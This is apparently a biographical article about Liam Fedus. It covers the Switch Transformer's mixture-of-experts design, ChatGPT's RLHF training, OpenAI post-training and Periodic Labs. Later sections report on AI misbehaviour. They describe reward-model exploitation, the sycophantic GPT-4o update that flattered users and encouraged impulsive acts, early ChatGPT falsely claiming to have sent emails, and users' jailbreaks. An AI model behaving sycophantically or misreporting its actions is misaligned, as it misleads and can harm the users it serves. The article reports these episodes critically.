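# Liam Fedus: the Switch Transformer, post-training at OpenAI and Periodic Labs

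## From physics to the Switch Transformer

William (Liam) Fedus is a machine-learning researcher who trained as a physicist. He co-wrote the Switch Transformer paper at Google, helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and in 2025 co-founded Periodic Labs, which trains AI systems on results from its own laboratory experiments.

Fedus became interested in machine learning through particle detectors. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview, Fedus came from rural Maine, studied physics at MIT and worked on DMTPC, a project to detect the direction of incoming dark-matter particles. Working out a particle's direction and energy from raw detector signals is essentially a machine-learning problem. After a short time in finance, Fedus studied particle physics at UC San Diego and encountered the same problem again when reconstructing particle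 tracks for CERN.

Fedus worked at Google from June 2016 to July 2022, according to his entry in The Org, a directory of company staff. He started as an intern, applying image-recognition networks to microscope images of cells, and then worked at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group. He also completed a doctorate in computer science in Montreal under Yoshua Bengio and Hugo Larochelle. He moved to OpenAI in 2022, began leading its post-training team in October 2024, and left in March 2025 to start Periodic Labs.

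### Parameters, tokens and the two stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training sets its parameters, the adjustable numbers in that chain. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts missing or upcoming tokens in an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The pretrained network predicts text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant or reasoner. The Decoder's *OpenAI's post-training chief William Fedus departs to launch science startup* gives a recent example, improving mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher reward scores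 more likely.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes pretraining the larger of two models on 33 trillion tokens. In post-training, the Chinese company used selected examples and reinforcement learning to train separate specialist versions for areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trained one model to imitate the specialists.

The Switch Transformer is an architecture used in pretraining that gives a network far more parameters without a matching increase in computation per token.

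### One expert per token

Nearly all language models are Transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers combine information from different tokens. Feed-forward layers then process each token by itself, multiplying it by two large grids of parameters. In a dense model every token goes through the same feed-forward parameters, so a layer with eight times the parameters requires eight times the arithmetic.

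A mixture of experts breaks that link. It contains several feed-forward networks, called experts. A small component called the router sends each token through only a few of them. With eight experts and one expert per token, the layer has eight times as many parameters but does almost the same amount of arithmetic.

Robert Jacobs and colleagues described an early form of the idea in 1991, using a gating network with local experts. Li (2026) points out in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that all the experts in such early designs usually ran on every input, so adding experts still added computation. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google ran only the few highest-scoring experts for each input. They conjectured that a token needed at least two experts, because the router could not learn to choose without comparing one expert's result with another's.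 GShard, a 2020 translation system from Google with 600 billion parameters, followed this rule and used two.

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) dropped the rule and sent each token to one expert, which contradicted Shazeer's earlier conjecture.

The router works as follows. It multiplies the token's representation x, a list of numbers, by its own small grid of parameters to get one score hᵢ for each expert. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

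pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three experts become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token goes to the expert with the highest value, and the layer multiplies that expert's output by the same value, here 0.67. This multiplication makes one-expert routing trainable. Without it, the training algorithm would have no signal for adjusting the router, since a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the choice of expert unchanged. Multiplying by pᵢ makes the output vary smoothly with pᵢ, so the algorithm can raise or lower pᵢ depending on whether the expert helped.

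The router never receives evidence about how a different expert would have done. Fedus and colleagues therefore added about one per cent random noise to the router during training, so that it would sometimes choose the lower-scoring of two nearly tied experts, but the measured benefit was tiny.

When each token goes to one expert instead of two, each expert needs room for at most half as many tokens, less data travels between chips, and the code is simpler.

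### Capacity, dropped tokens and the balancing loss

Google trained these models on TPUs, its own AI chips, whose software required the size of every array in advance. The number of tokens that will choose a given expert is unknown until the router runs. The paper's solution was to give each expert a fixed number of places:

expert capacity = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

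With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, an even split would give each expert 128 tokens, and the factor raises the limit to 160. If the router sends 200 tokens to the same expert, it processes 160 of them and the other 40 skip it. A bypass called the residual connection, present in every Transformer layer, carries the representations of these "dropped" tokens unchanged to the next layer. A capacity factor of 1.6 would have made room for all 200, but the chips would then reserve about 1,600 places for 1,024 tokens, wasting much of that memory and arithmetic.

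In the experiments, fewer than one per cent of tokens typically overflowed. Fedus and colleagues tried rerouting these tokens to their next-best expert, a method they called "No-Token-Left-Behind", but found no gain.

Low overflow depends on the router spreading tokens fairly evenly, and nothing in the task of predicting text guarantees that. An expert that receives more tokens early on also gets more training. So the authors added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

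balancing loss = α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With 8 experts and perfectly even routing, every fᵢ and Pᵢ equals 1/8. The products fᵢPᵢ sum to 8 × 1/64, or 1/8, and multiplying by N gives 1. The table compares this with less even cases, assuming the probabilities match the token shares and the remaining tokens divide equally among the other seven experts.

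| Share of tokens at the busiest of 8 experts | N · Σ fᵢPᵢ | Loss with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (even) | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| 19.5% (200 of 1,024) | 1.05 | 0.0105 |
| 50% | 2.29 | 0.0229 |
| 100% | 8.00 | 0.0800 |

The overflow in the example above therefore adds very little to the balancing loss, while a collapse onto one expert raises it to eight times its minimum. Gradients flow only through P, because f is a count and so is not differentiable. The gradient for each Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so the loss pushes the busiest expert's probability down the most. Fedus and his co-authors tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main task.

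Training could still fail. The softmax uses exponentials, which magnify rounding errors, and the fast 16-bit number format the authors wanted to use rounds coarsely. A 32-expert model diverged when it used 16-bit numbers throughout, but trained at 1,160 examples per second when it used 32-bit numbers throughout. Using 32-bit numbers only inside the router gave the same quality at 1,390 examples per second, as fast as using 16-bit numbers throughout. The authors also cut the variance of the parameters' random starting values tenfold, which makes a typical value about a third as large, and the spread in early results between repeated runs fell from 0.68 to 0.01 on their quality measure.

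### The results of 2021

The yardstick was T5, Google's family of dense Transformers. The measure was negative log perplexity, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token; it is always below zero, and closer to zero is better. The paper's summary of its models pairs dense and sparse versions with equal arithmetic:

| Model | Parameters | Operations per text sequence | Quality after 500,000 steps |
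|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base (dense) | 0.2 billion | 124 billion | −1.556 |
| Switch-Base | 7 billion | 124 billion | −1.306 |
| T5-Large (dense) | 0.7 billion | 425 billion | −1.350 |
| Switch-Large | 26 billion | 425 billion | −1.177 |
| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | −1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | −1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 0.89 trillion | −1.043 |

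At every size, the sparse model did better for the same amount of arithmetic. Routing and communication add time, so the authors also compared models by elapsed time on identical hardware. A 64-expert Switch-Base matched T5-Base in one-seventh of the time. This is the paper's most quoted speed-up, and it applies to a small model. The speed-up was 2.5-fold against the stronger T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token.

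The evidence for using one expert instead of two was weaker. With a capacity factor of 1.0, the one-expert model reached a set quality in 62.8 hours and the two-expert model in 80.1. With a factor of 2.0, the two-expert model was faster, taking 68.7 hours to the one-expert model's 72.8. One-expert routing was faster when memory was tight, as Fedus and his co-authors expected it to be in very large models.

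Switch-C, the model that made the paper famous, had about 1.6 trillion parameters, with 2,048 experts in each layer. It had about 140 times as many parameters as T5-XXL but used about one-seventh of the arithmetic per sequence. On the same compute budget, it reached a given quality four times as fast as T5-XXL. Parameter count is a poor measure of a sparse model's computation because each token passes through only one expert in each layer. Describing such a model therefore requires both its total parameters, which determine the memory it needs, and its active parameters, which roughly determine the arithmetic.

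The AI conference HumanX introduced Fedus in 2026 as having "led the first trillion-parameter neural networks". The Switch Transformer paper has three authors and lists Fedus and Barret Zoph as equal contributors. "First" needs qualifying too, because the GShard team had earlier tried to train a trillion-parameter model and run into instability. The Switch team's achievement was to train one stably and efficiently.

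Since few users could run such a model, Fedus and colleagues tested distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". They started the student from the teacher's non-expert parameters and trained it on a mixture of one quarter teacher predictions and three quarters true answers. A dense student of 223 million parameters kept 29% of the quality that a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher had gained from sparsity. With a 14.7-billion-parameter teacher, about 66 times the student's size, it kept 28%.

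### What the extra parameters cost

The most obvious drawback of a sparse model is the memory it takes up. The router may send a token to any expert, so all the experts have to stay loaded. At two bytes per parameter, Switch-C fills about 3.1 terabytes. In *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022), Fedus, Dean and Zoph write that a sparse model always looks worse than a dense one when the two are compared per parameter. Sparsity is useful when many machines are already working in parallel and can share the storage, but a dense model is the better choice for someone who wants the best model that fits on four chips.

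The experts sit on different chips, so a token's representation must travel to its expert and back. Many routing methods need two rounds of exchange among all the chips as the model computes its predictions, and two more as training works backwards through the layers. A slow network can cancel out the savings.

Switch-Base and Switch-Large mostly beat their dense counterparts after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples for a particular task), but the largest models' results were disappointing. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Switch-XXL scored 87.5 against 89.3 for T5, though T5 had been trained on about twice as much text. On the reading test SQuAD, Switch-C scored 87.7 and Switch-XXL 89.6, even though the two were about equally good at predicting text and Switch-C had four times as many parameters. Switch-XXL did better on questions of fact,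 scoring 47.5 on TriviaQA against 42.9 for the best earlier T5. Extra parameters seemed to help a model store facts more than they helped it reason. Switch-XXL was also sometimes unstable in training, a problem the authors called unsolved.

### ST-MoE and the retreat from sheer size

A year later, an overlapping team fixed many of these problems in *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to make sparse models stable and easier to fine-tune. Fedus was again an equal first contributor. The acknowledgements thank Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a Google Brain colleague who later co-founded Periodic Labs with Fedus.

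They attribute the instability to rounding errors. Suppose ten of the router's scores are 128 and one is 128.5. The 16-bit format rounds the last to 128, and the probability of the leading expert falls from 0.142 to 0.091. Larger scores produce larger errors, so their remedy, the router z-loss, is a small penalty on large scores. For each token it takes the logarithm of Σ exp(hⱼ) and squares it, then averages the results over the batch. Four of six ordinary runs were stable, compared with all three runs with the z-loss, which also had slightly better quality. A cruder remedy, strictly limiting how far the parameters could move at each step, also stabilised all three runs that used it but made the model much worse.

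The fine-tuning trouble looked like overfitting, memorising the examples without learning the task. The sparse model did worse than the dense one on a SuperGLUE task with only 250 training examples, but clearly better on a task with more than 100,000. Sparse models also worked better with smaller batches and higher learning rates, and using a dense model's settings could completely hide their advantage.

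Zoph and colleagues also reversed the 2021 paper's central recommendation, which was to send each token to one expert. Training at eight times the scale, they recommended two experts because the second brought a small gain, about one-twentieth of the benefit of tripling a dense model's size, with almost no loss of speed. They also dropped the router noise because it hurt quality in larger models. Their final model had 269 billion parameters and 64 experts per layer, each larger than Switch-C's, and did about 23 times as much arithmetic per sequence. It set records on several benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, where it scored 91.2. The team included all three Switch authors, and they were unusually direct in correcting their earlier paper, writing in the conclusion that the new work tempers its "over-exuberance for scale".

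The word "expert" can be misleading. In the same paper, the team reported that some experts in the half of the network that reads the input handled mostly punctuation, verbs or proper names, rather than subjects such as law or chemistry. They found no meaningful specialisation in the half that writes the output, and the experts in a multilingual model did not divide the work by language.

In September 2022, it was still unclear whether sparsity would keep helping as models grew. The review by Fedus and colleagues discusses a scaling study whose extrapolated results implied that sparsity would no longer benefit base models beyond about 900 billion parameters. They noted that all the models in that study had trained on only 130 billion tokens, and that the answer might change with more.

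### What open models kept

By 2025 the mixture of experts had become a common design for large models with public parameters, but one-expert routing had not. The later rows of this table use figures from Li.

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Switch-C (2021) | 2,048 | 1 |
| ST-MoE-32B (2022) | 64 | 2 |
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 128 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 |
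| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 |

Newer models split the feed-forward layer into many small experts and run several at once, so the router can combine knowledge more finely with the same amount of computation. Some, including DeepSeek's but not Qwen3, add a shared expert that processes every token and holds the knowledge all tokens need. Kimi K2's developers reported that quality still improved as they added experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed, which supports the main idea behind the 2021 Switch Transformer.

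The balancing loss is still used, but in a reduced role. A penalty strong enough to balance the load can also pull the parameters away from the main task. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on routing, describes the alternative used in DeepSeek-V3. Each expert has a bias, a number that shifts its score when the router picks experts. After each batch, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of the others. The bias affects only the selection, not the weight given to an expert's output. According to the same paper, the model scores each expert separately, whereas the Switch router applies a softmax across all of them. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps the bias method and adds a slight balancing loss within each text sequence to prevent extreme imbalance. In the model's first few expert layers, a fixed formula replaces learned routing and assigns experts according to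 the token's identity.

The z-loss has stayed in use longer in its original form. OLMoE, an open research model, was trained with it at the same weight as in ST-MoE, 0.001. *OLMoE* (2024) compares training with and without the z-loss and reports that it led to fewer spikes and better quality but slowed training by about 2%.

The speed-ups reported in 2021 were measured against dense models that are now long outdated. Models still use the architecture's main premise, that total parameters and arithmetic per token can grow separately, but with a different balance between the two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, almost exactly as many as Switch-C. It activates 49 billion of them for each token, whereas Switch-C did about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 2 billion parameters.

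## ChatGPT and the leadership of post-training at OpenAI

At Google, Fedus worked mainly on the design of networks for pretraining. At OpenAI he turned to post-training, beginning with the project that became ChatGPT. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led that project, described post-training in Patel's May 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* as narrowing a model that can imitate anything on the web to one persona, a helpful assistant.

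### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it briefly described how it had trained the model (OpenAI, 2022). It started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series and used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the examples it had used for InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions, and trained GPT-3.5 to imitate them all.

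The next step used comparisons. OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The pairs train a reward model, a network that reads a conversation and an answer and produces a single score, r. The standard formula for turning two scores into a predicted preference is:

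P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer A. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability it gives to the trainers' choices. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave them unchanged, and no particular score means "correct".

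Reinforcement learning comes last. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) changes the chatbot's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people compared. With enough training, the chatbot would find strange answers that score well and that no person would like. InstructGPT's training therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the one that had learned only by imitating answers written by people. In its simplest form:

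adjusted reward = r − β · log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the current chatbot gives to the answer, p_start is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer scores 2.0. If the chatbot has become 20 times as likely to write it, the penalty is 0.3 and the adjusted reward is 1.7. If an odd answer scores 2.5 but has become a million times as likely, the penalty is 1.4 and the adjusted reward is 1.1.

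Most of this was several years old. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the preference formula in 1952. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach, with the drift penalty, to language models in 2019. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used the approach for summaries in 2020, and Long Ouyang and colleagues then built InstructGPT. Fedus did not co-write any of these papers.

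Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people involved for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Fedus, one of the four, said that ChatGPT came from the same language model as InstructGPT, with some conversational data and a slightly tuned training process. The conversational data still had a large effect. Schulman told Patel that "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" is a confusing task for the model and for the people labelling its answers, whereas most people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. About 30 examples of the chatbot admitting that it could not do such things corrected this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention.

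### Credit and recollection

OpenAI lists itself as the author of the 2022 announcement and thanks more than 80 people. Schulman and Barret Zoph, Fedus's co-author on the Switch Transformer, come first. The next ten names, including Fedus's, are in alphabetical order by first name, and then the order breaks off. Fedus is eighth overall, but because of the alphabetical order, his position doesn't indicate his share of the work. The first twelve names look like the core research group, so "co-creator of ChatGPT" is a fair description of Fedus if it means a member of that group. Manke, writing for the University of California, credits Schulman with leading the team.

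In October 2026 Fedus recalled the project on Brendan Foody's podcast The Frontier. According to 机器之心, on Fedus's first day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, showed the new recruits GPT-4, which had just finished training. Fedus thought it was about a year and a half ahead of anything he had seen, though it still invented facts and failed at mathematics. Nobody knew what product to make from it. The team discussed a writing bot, a coding bot and a meeting bot that would take notes and send out task lists. Schulman insisted on something general and decided on a chatbot.

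This is one participant's memory, four years later, and others tell the story differently. In Schulman's account, chat grew out of WebGPT, his earlier project on answering questions with the help of a web browser, because people who ask questions want to ask follow-up questions. His group worked on a chat assistant based on GPT-3.5 for most of 2022, so in his account chat was not a late choice among ways to use GPT-4. When GPT-4 finished training that August, excitement about it made people forget chat "for a little while". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, also remembers prototypes for meetings and coding. But *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of an interview, gives a different reason for dropping them: testers kept trying to use each prototype for everything else the model could do. These accounts can all be true, since a research project may have been under way while a product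 group was still looking for a use for it, but they make it harder to treat the general chatbot as one person's decision.

Fedus also estimated that about 90% of the friends and relatives with early access to GPT-4 did not care much about it. He took this as a bad sign at the time, but later gave more weight to the 5 to 10% who used it every day and complained whenever an update replaced a version they liked. In 2023, however, he had told Heaven that the private beta "had given us confidence", and Schulman said that testers liked the product. Fedus may have been describing different trials, since his later estimate was about GPT-4, while ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5.

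Accounts of the staff's guesses about user numbers also conflict. Fedus remembers guesses of 10,000 and 50,000, and says the boldest colleague guessed 1 million. A press report that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog puts the highest bet at 100,000 users in the first week. ChatGPT passed 1 million users within five days. By either account, nearly everyone guessed far too low, which fits the modest launch. In *Inside ChatGPT*, Rachitsky describes a ten-day sprint from the decision to ship to the release of the product, which was originally called "Chat with GPT-3.5".

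By then, developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 for months through a programming interface that continued whatever text they supplied. Fedus explained that to get a poem in a certain style, a user had to write something like an introduction to a famous author's newly discovered lost poem and let the model continue. With ChatGPT, the user could ask for the poem. He also thinks the product needed the better base model and would have failed if built on GPT-3.

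### From Zoph to Fedus, and afterwards

Zoph later ran post-training as a vice president of research. He left OpenAI in September 2024, as did its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and its chief research officer, Bob McGrew. *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs* (McKay, 2024) reported Fedus's promotion in October. Metz, a senior researcher leaving after two years, was also among the first twelve people named in the ChatGPT announcement.

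The team prepared models for public release, and McKay lists robustness, reliability and safety among its concerns. In May 2024, Patel told Schulman that the current GPT-4 was rated about 100 Elo points above the original, and Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the preference formula on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

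While Fedus led the team, OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, in December 2024 and the smaller o3-mini in January 2025. In February it released GPT-4.5 and deep research, which searches the web and writes reports. Much of this work had begun earlier, and OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, before Fedus's promotion. Pretraining, reasoning, safety and product teams all contributed to these releases, so their timing doesn't establish what Fedus personally built.

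Fedus left in March 2025, after about five months in the post. It is unclear who directly succeeded him. Yann Dubois was co-leading a team called Post-training Frontiers by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, but he may not have taken over Fedus's job.

Zoph and Metz had meanwhile co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati. In January 2026 both returned to OpenAI with their colleague Sam Schoenholz. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, write that Zoph would report to Fidji Simo, the head of applications, and that Metz and Schoenholz would report to him. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) confirms the hires and that Zoph would report to Simo. Zoph did not return to his old post, and a week later Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's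 former head of sales is entering VC*, reported that a reorganisation had put him in charge of the company's push to sell to businesses.

### Preference and correctness

On The Frontier, Fedus described the weakness of RLHF. A reward model trained on the question "do you prefer answer A or B?" mostly learns style, intent and form, and is not very sensitive to whether the mathematics, code or facts are right. ChatGPT could still succeed because it only had to be useful enough for people to want it.

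OpenAI had acknowledged much of this when it announced ChatGPT in 2022. The chatbot sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to correct it. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Human examples could also mislead it, because trainers wrote them from their own knowledge and the ideal answer depends on what the model knows. The chatbot became wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

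A verifiable reward comes instead from checking whether an answer is correct. The check can be a set of software tests for a program, or a comparison with the known answer for a mathematics problem. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. One answer sets out its steps neatly but arrives at 398, while another gives only the correct result, 408. If the reward model scores the neat answer 1.2 and the short one 0.2, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer the wrong answer, and training will make the chatbot more likely to produce it. A checker gives the wrong answer 0 and the right one 1, regardless of how they are presented.

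The learning procedure can stay much the same. Web Directions' *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, an account of an interview with the OpenAI researcher Josh McGrath, describes both approaches as policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. Data quality and how far the developer can trust the reward matter more than the procedure. In Fedus's view, verifiable rewards combined with long reasoning made coding agents possible, since an agent can run its code, see what fails and try again.

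Verification applies to fewer tasks, though, because there is no test for whether a letter of condolence is kind, as there is for whether a program returns the right number. A general assistant still needs some measure of what people want, and two of the achievements Fedus highlights from his time at OpenAI concern how to measure this.

### Reasoning models in chat

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before answering. Sequoia Capital, introducing an interview with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, wrote that o1 learned to backtrack and correct itself when given more time to think, and that it did especially well in science and mathematics. Fedus had a private test question about quantum mechanics that every earlier model had answered badly. Reasoning models were the first to start getting it right, and their ability to correct themselves impressed him.

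The same habit can make a poor chatbot. Fedus gives the example of a user who asks "How are you?" and waits three minutes while the model thinks. His team had to teach models to judge how much thought a message needed. A checker alone cannot teach this, because it can confirm a final answer without showing whether a user would have wanted to wait for it. The team also had to teach models to reason differently about different subjects, such as solving an equation and planning an essay. 机器之心 reports that bringing reasoning models into chat is among the work Fedus is proudest of.

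### Learning from users, and the GPT-4o update

Fedus is also proud of what he calls a data flywheel, in which people use the product, their reactions improve the model, and the better model attracts more use. He counts it as an important achievement that the team found predictable scaling laws for user feedback, which would let it forecast the gain from collecting more. 机器之心's account of the interview gives neither the size of the gains nor the measure used.

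An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed how learning from user feedback can go wrong. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025, the month after Fedus left, and nothing OpenAI has published about the episode ties it to him. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

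In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account, which Willison (2025) quotes, says that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this change and others, including ones involving memory and fresher data, had each looked helpful alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

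An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.5, while the expected thumbs-up reward is 0.6 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the two rewards count equally, the candid answer wins by 1.6 to 1.4. If the thumbs-up reward counts double, the flattering answer wins by 2.3 to 2.2, even though users' ratings have not changed.

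More feedback of the same kind would not have solved this. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that some of OpenAI's testers found the model slightly "off". Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and the automated tests had missed it. OpenAI released the update anyway because it did well in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users who receive different versions. Those tests measured roughly what the new reward had encouraged, so they were unlikely to reveal its side effects. Similarly, a scaling law for user feedback can predict how fast approval will rise, but not whether the approved answers are good for users.

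### The case for releasing early

Fedus defends OpenAI's practice of releasing systems early and improving them as problems appear. He argued on The Frontier that the company should release them as soon as it can, so that the world has time to adapt and developers learn where their systems fail. He had already told Heaven in 2023 that a cycle of deployment, feedback and refinement would produce "the most aligned and capable technology". He also favors early release because, he says, people who work closely on a model mostly see its faults, which makes them poor judges of how useful it will be to others.

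ChatGPT's makers misjudged how popular it would be, and Schulman told Heaven that he had underestimated how closely people would examine its politics. Within weeks of the launch, users had found jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and OpenAI added them to its training and testing data. Jan Leike, then head of the company's alignment team, said that it is very hard to foresee the real safety problems before deployment, but that this was no excuse for failing to deal with the problems a company does foresee.

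OpenAI staff and outside groups had tried to break the model in 2022, and in limited tests it seemed somewhat more factual and safer than other available models. That comparison made sense for a chatbot based on a model already in public use, but it would be a weaker argument for releasing a system with new and dangerous abilities, where the first failure might be serious. According to the report that Willison quoted, many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched.

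Public use exposed the fault in the GPT-4o update within days, and OpenAI could restore an earlier version, so in that sense early release worked as Fedus says it should. But some testers had already noticed that something was wrong, and the company gave more weight to favourable reactions from users. OpenAI now measures sycophancy before every model release, according to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*.

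## Leaving OpenAI and the case for building laboratories

Fedus announced on X in March 2025 that he was leaving OpenAI. He wrote that he wanted to apply AI to physics, and his new company would use it to discover materials. He said OpenAI was "planning to invest in and partner with my new company". McKay reported in *OpenAI’s Post-Training Head Liam Fedus Departs to Launch AI-Powered Materials Science Startup* that OpenAI had confirmed this.

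His co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, has a physics doctorate from Harvard and had run materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. There he led the work on GNoME, a system that predicted new crystal structures. The two met in a company gym at Google Brain around 2017, when Cubuk wanted help flipping a heavy tyre. Cubuk recalled in an October 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, that their later conversations often turned to quantum mechanics or superconductivity. According to 机器之心, Fedus said on The Frontier that GNoME had used active learning, in which a model picks the examples it will learn from next, but no language model. Both men thought active learning and language models should be combined.

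Cubuk told Bort (2025), in *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*, that three advances made 2025 the right time. Robotic arms had become reliable at powder synthesis, which makes a solid material by mixing powders and heating them until they react. Machine-learning simulations could now handle complex materials, and language models had learned to reason.

Fedus regards faster science as the main aim of AI, ahead of automating office work, and calls chatbots "a great milestone along the way". The company wants to sell assistants to engineers in industries such as semiconductors, space and defence, which is closer to office work than that aim suggests. One prospective customer asked for help automating simulations and matching data formats. Fedus says commercial success will pay for the science.

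### The launch and its backers

Periodic Labs launched on 30 September 2025 with $300 million and a team of about 30, roughly half of them machine-learning researchers and half physicists or chemists. *AI Startup Periodic Labs Raises $300M for Scientific Research* (Parisi, 2025) reports that more than 20 researchers had left Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies to join. Early hires included Alexandre Passos, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and Eric Toberer, a materials scientist known for work on superconductors. The company started in a makeshift San Francisco site while it prepared a laboratory in Menlo Park, and its robots were not yet running in October 2025.

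Its first advisers included Zhi-Xun Shen and Steven Kivelson of Stanford, who study superconductors through experiment and theory, and Mercouri Kanatzidis of Northwestern, an expert on synthesis. *Periodic Labs*, a June 2026 venture-firm study by Contrary Research, also lists the Nobel laureate chemist Carolyn Bertozzi.

Accounts differ on who led the funding round. Bort names the venture firm Felicis. Fedus wrote in his launch post, quoted in Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*, that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the round and Felicis participated. Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, also announced that his firm was leading the round, so the evidence clearly favours a16z. The confusion may have arisen because Felicis moved first. Peter Deng, a former OpenAI colleague of Fedus who had joined Felicis at the start of 2025, describes in *Building a New Way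 to Do Science* how he committed "on the spot" to write the company's first cheque. Periodic had no name or bank account at that point, and Felicis's lawyer pointed out that there was no company to sign a contract with.

The founders told Bort that OpenAI did not invest, and Fedus declined to say why. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI considered investing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025). It is unclear whether the planned partnership went ahead. In September 2025 OpenAI announced its own science unit, OpenAI for Science, under vice president Kevin Weil.

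### The 2026 round

By March 2026 Periodic reportedly had customers in the semiconductor industry and some revenue. That month Bloomberg reported funding talks at a valuation of about $7 billion, according to a headline listed in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Periodic Labs News & Updates*. In May Iain Martin of Forbes reported advanced talks to raise at least $500 million at a $7.5 billion valuation. gentic.news' summary of the Forbes article, *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation, Raises $500M for AI Science*, names AMP, which Midha founded after leaving a16z, as the lead investor. Midha had also backed the first round, so the second is weaker evidence of independent confidence than its size suggests.

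The round very probably closed. The *Periodic Labs IPO* page on Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares, lists a $750 million share sale on 3 June 2026 at a valuation of $7.5 billion, with AMP as the key investor. It also lists two smaller blocks worth $58 million together. Forge estimates valuations from certificates of incorporation, the filings that set out which shares a company may issue. Such a filing usually accompanies a completed deal, but it does not prove that investors bought every share. On 12 June Contrary Research still described the round as unconfirmed, and Periodic does not appear to have announced it.

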